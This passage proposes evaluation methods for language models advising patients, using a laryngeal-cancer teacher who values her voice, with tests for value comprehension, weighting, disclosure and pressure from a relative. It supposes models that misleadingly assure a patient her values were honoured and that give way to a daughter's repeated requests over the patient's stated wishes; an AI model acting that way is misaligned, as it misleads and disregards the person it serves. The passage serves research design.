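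The summaries are harder to classify because the models may not have recognised that the details mattered, or may have recognised it and still favoured medical facts. Asking the same models directly what each patient cared about would help distinguish these explanations. If they answered correctly from the transcript, they had understood the details well enough and left them out anyway.

The distinction is also not clear-cut, because understanding someone includes knowing how much a thing matters to her. Suppose a model interprets the teacher's remark that she could not live without her voice as mild regret. It will report that she values her voice, but conclude that 15 more survivors in 100 matter more, and recommend surgery. Another model might correctly identify how strongly she feels and still give the same advice.

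To tell them apart, researchers could ask a model in one conversation which treatment the patient would choose, and in another which treatment it recommends. They would repeat both questions while varying the difference in survival, and note where each answer changes. Suppose the teacher says she would accept surgery only if it saved at least 25 more patients in 100 (an invented figure). If the model predicts that she would accept it at 10, it has misjudged how much her voice matters to her. If it correctly predicts 25 but recommends surgery from 10 upwards, it has understood her but given her view less weight than she does. Asking for a recommendation without including her statement would show whether the statement had changed the advice.

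It can be reasonable to recommend something other than what she would choose. A good surgeon might tell her that she would probably prefer radiation, but that he still advises surgery because she may be underestimating how well people live with a valve. She could then argue with him, whereas she would have nothing to argue with if a model recommended surgery while assuring her that it had taken her values into account. The researchers should therefore also record whether the model tells the patient that its advice departs from what she wants. They should put the same cases to doctors who know where each patient would change her mind, to get some idea of how far the advice ought to move.

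The test could also include relatives. The researchers would give the model a clear, dated statement of what the teacher wanted, then have a simulated daughter repeatedly ask for the opposite. At the end, they would ask the model what the teacher herself had wanted. If it could not report her wishes, or gave the daughter's view as the teacher's, it would have lost track of whose wishes were whose. If it answered correctly but had already agreed to the daughter's request, it would have given way to her while still able to report what the teacher wanted.
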